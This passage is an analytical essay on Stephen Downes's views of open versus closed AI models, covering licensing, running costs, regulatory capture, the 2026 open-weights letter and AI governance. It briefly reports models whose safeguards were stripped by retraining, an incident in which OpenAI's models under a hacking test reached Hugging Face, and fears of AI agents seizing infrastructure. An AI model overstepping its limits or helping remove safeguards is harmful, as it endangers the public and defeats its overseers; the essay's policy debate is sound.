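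That is already happening to some extent, as website owners block AI crawlers. Developers who respect those blocks, as the Apertus team did, now start with less training data than the companies that copied the sites before they were blocked.

They also need money. In his 2025 post on openness, Belshaw called cost the biggest barrier to open AI and noted that even DeepSeek's R1, a cheap model for its time, cost millions of dollars to train. In a reply to a reader, Hong accepted that the scale of these models currently "forces a centralized, corporate structure". "Anybody can create AI", Downes said in 2025, but he added that the really big and powerful kind takes "buckets of money". Universities and governments can sometimes find that money, but most of the programmers whose code went into the models can't.

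Even if many groups could afford to train models, Downes's answer wouldn't address Hong's question, which was what the owners of existing models owe to the people whose work they used. Those people would still have no share in the closed models and no access to their weights. Given Downes's own account of extraction and resale, this should bother him more than it seems to. In June 2026 he quoted a defence of AI companies as "toolmakers, not platform owners", and suggested that if the same was true in education, open educators should reframe their discussion. His suggestion was conditional, but the description is a poor fit for companies that collect a tax, which toolmakers don't usually do.

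Hong's remedy is reclamation, which Hong sought in the January essay through copyleft licences. These let anyone use and change a program provided they share their version on the same terms. Free-software developers have tightened these licences whenever companies found a way around them. In 2007, for example, they wrote one to cover programs that companies ran as online services without distributing them. Hong proposed a new licence that would allow training on code but require the model's developer to document the data and release the weights. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to do the same, and offering it through an API would count as distributing it.

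This plan would fail under Downes's view of copyright. A licence can set conditions only on uses that need permission. If learning from a work isn't copying it, a company can train on the code and ignore the licence. Hong had conceded that a competent lawyer could make this case under present law. A new licence also wouldn't cover code that developers have already released under older licences.

In February, Hong accepted part of the criticism in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*, admitting to having pushed licensing "too far to the front". Critics had objected that reclaiming AI would mean spending billions of dollars to build a rival to GPT, with the same environmental damage. Hong answered that governments might instead compel companies to release their existing models, or pay for public ones.

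Compulsory release would give contributors something that Downes's answer doesn't, and the models wouldn't need retraining. It would also need a government willing to confront the companies. Hong calls it "a fair and hard question" whether any political force could achieve this. Downes dismissed regulation in 2024 because he thought it wouldn't affect the extraction and resale of knowledge, but a law that made companies release their weights would help end it.

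## Corporate control, running costs and the safety case for closed models

If a law forced companies to release their weights, people would still need computers to run them on. Downes noticed this problem in an undated comment, apparently from years before ChatGPT. He passed on an article's argument that the data and software for machine learning were becoming free, and that companies like Amazon and Google really wanted to sell computing power. They can charge more for it when everything else is free, and although anyone can write an algorithm, it takes a large enterprise to build a data centre. "So that's the play," he concluded. If he was right, companies can give models away and still control much of AI.

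### Lock-in and moats

Downes's recent comments are more about companies that lock customers in. In a January essay, Downes (2026) predicted that AI providers would "very likely induce artificial scarcity" and live off rents. He imagined parents whose school requires one AI service while their telephone company supports another, and whose car won't run without monthly payments to a third. He was less worried in an earlier comment, where he listed corporate oligopoly among the things that critics of AI exaggerate.

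In August 2026 Downes endorsed Tim O'Reilly's attack on monopolies and "moats", meaning barriers that protect a company from competitors. But O'Reilly's remedy is quite different from Downes's. O'Reilly calls open weights "just table stakes" and thinks they get far too much attention in public debate. He says the Apache web server beat Netscape's and Microsoft's because anyone could add to it without asking permission. He argues that a market stays open when people can easily swap one component for another. He praises Anthropic, which sells closed models, for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. He thinks such standards keep the market open whether the weights are open or closed.

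This would let Downes's imaginary family move their records from one service to another, but it wouldn't show anyone what a model was trained on, or help if every good model became unavailable at once.

Something close to that happened in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both for all its customers in order to comply. Downes, who is Canadian, had tried Fable on a security scan of his own software. It found a new problem and quickly used up his small budget. Downes remarked only that the government had given Anthropic's competitors a gift. But the order is a better argument for downloadable models than most of those he has made, because no government can switch off a copy that a college already holds. (Access came back. Willison was using Fable 5 again by early August.)

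### DeepSeek's price and its censorship

When the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, it seemed that building a strong model might not require a giant corporation. Downes quoted a report that DeepSeek had built its model for "about $6 million in training costs", compared with hundreds of millions at OpenAI. He thought it would be "cool" if open-source AI could cost so much less, but warned that it was early days and that problems might still emerge.

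He was right to be careful about the $6 million figure, which comes from DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model and covers only the rental price of the chips for the final training run. It leaves out the earlier research and experiments, as well as the cost of running the model for users. Another company couldn't have built V3 from nothing for $6 million.

Downes was less careful about censorship. Jisc, the British agency for technology in education, had raised concerns about what DeepSeek's model would refuse to discuss. Downes shared the concern but wrote, without giving evidence, that "we would be fooling ourselves" to think American models didn't have much the same degree of censorship. The comparison also does not distinguish a government's control of political speech from a company's rules about what its product will say. Both can be bad, but one may be worse than the other. In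 another comment from around that time, Downes said he felt "no more sanguine" about American AI than Chinese AI, and that AI should be an open endeavour because nobody really owns its basic principles.

Open weights offer a partial remedy for censorship of either kind, since anyone with enough skill can retrain the model to answer. Unfortunately, the same retraining can also remove the model's refusal to help with a crime.

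### What it costs to run an open model

On 18 August 2026 Downes wrote about the cost of running Command A Plus, an open model from the Canadian company Cohere. It needs at least one set of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Downes (2026) said costs $6 an hour to rent or $45,000 to buy. He remembered when CompuServe, an early online service, also cost $6 an hour, so he could imagine most people eventually being able to afford this. "But it won't be soon," he wrote. In the meantime he wanted people to build the open-source infrastructure that would make AI available to everyone when the time came.

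At these prices, buying the chips costs the same as renting them after 7,500 hours of use, or a little over ten months of running day and night. This excludes electricity, which might add $1,000, and the cost of a server to hold the chips and someone to maintain it. A person using the model for an hour a day would need more than twenty years to break even.

But one machine can serve many people. If thirty students shared a rented machine, each would pay 20 cents an hour, whereas CompuServe charged every user separately. Six dollars in the mid-1980s was also worth about three times what it is now. The comparison therefore makes the Cohere model seem less affordable than it is, at least for schools and libraries.

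Most users of open models don't need to run the hardware themselves. They can pay a hosting company for each use and switch to another host without changing models, whereas the owner of a closed model decides who may host it. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's index. The hosts still own the data centres, as Downes's early comment predicted, but they have to compete with each other.

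Small models cost even less to run. On 4 September, in *AI for Academic Libraries*, Downes (2026) commended an article by Kari Weaver on models that libraries can run on their own machines, which keeps readers' questions private. Weaver's examples include Olmo-3 and the 14-billion-weight versions of Ministral-3 and Qwen3. Compressed to four bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on many ordinary laptops. Olmo also comes with its training data. A library that wants help with routine tasks can therefore already have the kind of openness Downes asks for.

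Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 1.56 terabytes of weights. A B200 chip has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least nine to hold them. At Downes's prices, nine chips would cost $54 an hour to rent or about $405,000 to buy. His forecast of a long wait therefore looks right for the open models that come closest to the best closed ones, though the wait was already over for the models that Weaver recommends.

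### One closed model on each screen

Downes doesn't run language models locally. He once explained that he could run one on his laptop but chose not to, just as he doesn't run web servers on it. *Trying to be less of an AI hypocrite* (Downes, 2026), dated 24 November, responds to Doug Belshaw's account of moving away from OpenAI and Anthropic towards local and greener models. Downes encouraged the effort but admitted that he was still using both companies' products, "one on each screen", to write CList, software he hopes to turn into a service. He said he could never manage it without them. For him "the tradeoff isn't worth it", because working out how to run local models would take time and money that he preferred to spend on the project.

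Downes can favour open models and still use closed ones without hypocrisy, just as someone can want better public transport and still drive to work. He is a capable programmer with decades of experience and a strong preference for open tools, yet he finds open models too much trouble for serious work. Most teachers have less skill and less time. His experience suggests that the effort of setting everything up may be a bigger obstacle than the price of chips, which he emphasised in August.

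### The charge of regulatory capture

Downes suspects that some calls for safer AI are attempts to suppress competition. In an undated comment on a report about the history of open technology, he quoted a claim from the report that well-funded AI safety organisations had lobbied for rules that would ban existing open-source models. "I agree", he wrote, adding that "no small part of today's push for AI ethics" aimed at regulatory capture. He found this ironic because he thought most of the dangers of AI came from the commercial firms that would benefit.

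Downes's comment shifts from AI safety groups to "AI ethics", though different people often work in the two fields and they frequently disagree. He also names no group, law or payment. A safety group might lobby for a rule that would help a company because it believes the models are dangerous, rather than on the company's behalf.

Downes has a stronger case when he discusses the effects of regulation, whatever its intent. Commenting on a talk by the software developer Ines Montani, he relayed her view that large corporations needn't dominate AI, since open source produces better systems, and added that regulation favouring monopolies was "always a concern". A costly licence, for example, would hurt a university more than it would hurt Google.

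The events of July 2026 were a fair test of Downes's suspicion that closed companies want to ban their open rivals. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. But OpenAI and Google soon joined, and by 3 August the list had more than 270 names. The support of most of the closed companies is evidence against his suspicion.

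Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics had accused the company of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Downes (2026) linked to the letter on 27 July, described it and quoted two sentences, but gave no opinion.

### What the companies claimed and what they stood to gain

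Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let universities and small businesses build on strong models, keep prices down and prevent customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights once they are released and altered versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that many outsiders examining a model will find faults its maker missed. They add that closed models can also be stolen or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

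In a reply published three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as their makers intended. He argues that banning American businesses from using open models wouldn't help with these dangers, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

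Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities.

Companies and researchers on both sides of this dispute have something to gain. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi notes that Nvidia benefits when many customers train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and academics like Artzi need open ones for their research. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, so they benefit from free models in the way Downes's early comment described. Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors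 if Washington adopted its proposals on chips and distillation.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds it hard to understand why an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books complains about distillation. Downes should find this even harder to understand, because he maintains that learning from a book isn't copying it, and it's difficult to see why learning from a chatbot's answers would be.

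Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, but that doesn't determine whether Nvidia is right that open models are good at finding security flaws, or whether Anthropic is right that a dangerous model is hard to recall. Downes's charge of regulatory capture is a reason to read a proposed rule closely, but the argument for the rule still needs an answer.

### Misuse of released weights

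The strongest argument for keeping some models closed is that nobody can recall released weights or stop people from training away a model's refusals. The owner of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban users and fix weaknesses quickly. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. He also reported that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because these run offline, where moderation is unlikely. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes a model more resistant to tampering, but according to Casper a determined person can still overcome this.

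Downes doesn't appear to have written directly about the misuse of open weights. He comes closest in a comment that seems to be from June 2023, where he agreed that open-source AI should be able to "freely proliferate" and compete with the big companies. But he called the idea that there should be no regulatory barriers at all "stupid", since "it should be illegal to use AI for the things that are already illegal". In another comment, he singled out an effort to write Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid harmful uses, and quoted Paul Stacey's warning that openness "may lower the barriers to harmful uses", but didn't say whether he agreed with it.

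Punishing crimes works reasonably well for fraud and harassment, where the police can often find the culprit and one offence does limited damage. It works much less well against someone in another country, and hardly at all if a single attack could kill a great many people. A licence has the same weakness, because its terms won't deter someone planning an attack.

How much this matters depends on the kind of attack. The companies behind the open letter mostly have computer security in mind, where a defender can use a model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and treatments take years even in the best case. Both could be right, in which case it would make sense to judge each release by what the model can do in each field.

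Closed models' lead over open ones also helps some defenders more than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead at about six months and argues that closed models, if they were under control, could use that time to warn people and prepare. The essay treats this as some protection against an AI that tries to seize power, but presents deliberate misuse by people as more troubling. Six months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

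Closed models have caused harm too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident involving models it was running on an internal test of hacking ability, which Downes later called the "OpenAI hack of Hugging Face". As Mishcon de Reya observed, the incident didn't involve open weights. This supports the signatories' point that closed systems aren't inherently safe. But Hugging Face at least had a company to hold responsible, as Artzi notes, and it would have had nobody to hold responsible if an anonymous user had done the same with a downloaded model.

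Testing before release would deal with some of this. OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and released it after deciding it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard changes with every release and that no outsider oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

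Amodei's mandatory tests would apply to everyone, but they would be harder for open models to pass. Testers would have to assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards, so a model that is acceptable behind an API might fail as a download. Unless researchers find safeguards that are hard to remove, the rule could keep the most capable models closed without an explicit ban. Downes worries about this kind of effect, but it might be the right outcome if the tests were sound and someone other than the companies ran them.

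### Who should govern AI

Downes tends to see the danger of AI as a matter of who has power. When hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, he replied that the risk of extinction from any cause should be a priority, and that the statement had left out climate change. In February 2026 he wrote that the problem was how much power an AI might gain, not how intelligent it might be, and compared this to the power that society lets some people have. He reasoned that if we prevent people from gaining that much power, we can prevent AIs from gaining it too.

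Open models do help spread power, but the danger of misuse grows as more people have that power, so this reasoning does not address that danger.

In September 2026 Amodei published a proposal for AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models until oversight was in place. He cited the Hugging Face incident and feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) said the core question was whether the measures addressed the risk, and that it was "not clear to me they do". In support, he quoted an article reporting Anthropic's own earlier view that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. That is a sound objection to a pause by one company, but Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded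 favourably.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes an objection that fits Downes's outlook better. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei has since moved some way towards his critics. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei warned in a 30 November essay on what AI legislation should contain that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves.

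Downes has doubts about regulation. He told Panke that rules can't create the AI we want and at best prevent the AI we don't want, though they "might not even do that". He also thought it would be worse to give a few people a lot of control over AI. But a rule against dangerous releases is only meant to prevent the AI we don't want.

By October he was more sympathetic to public control. Downes (2026) thought there was "a good argument" for a proposal to create open, publicly governed alternatives to commercial AI platforms, built around open educational resources. He resisted its use of ethical design principles because people around the world don't agree on an ethical code. Separately, he wrote that "social and political institutions" are needed to govern technologies as consequential as AI.

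This is a sensible distinction. People who disagree about ethics still run courts and inspect aircraft together. But he didn't say what powers the institutions should have, including whether they could stop someone from publishing a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers may release more capable models openly once they have shown that doing so is safe, and must restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse. An institution with that authority would sometimes have to refuse to allow a release, and Downes would then have to give up part of his earlier view that open-source AI should proliferate freely.
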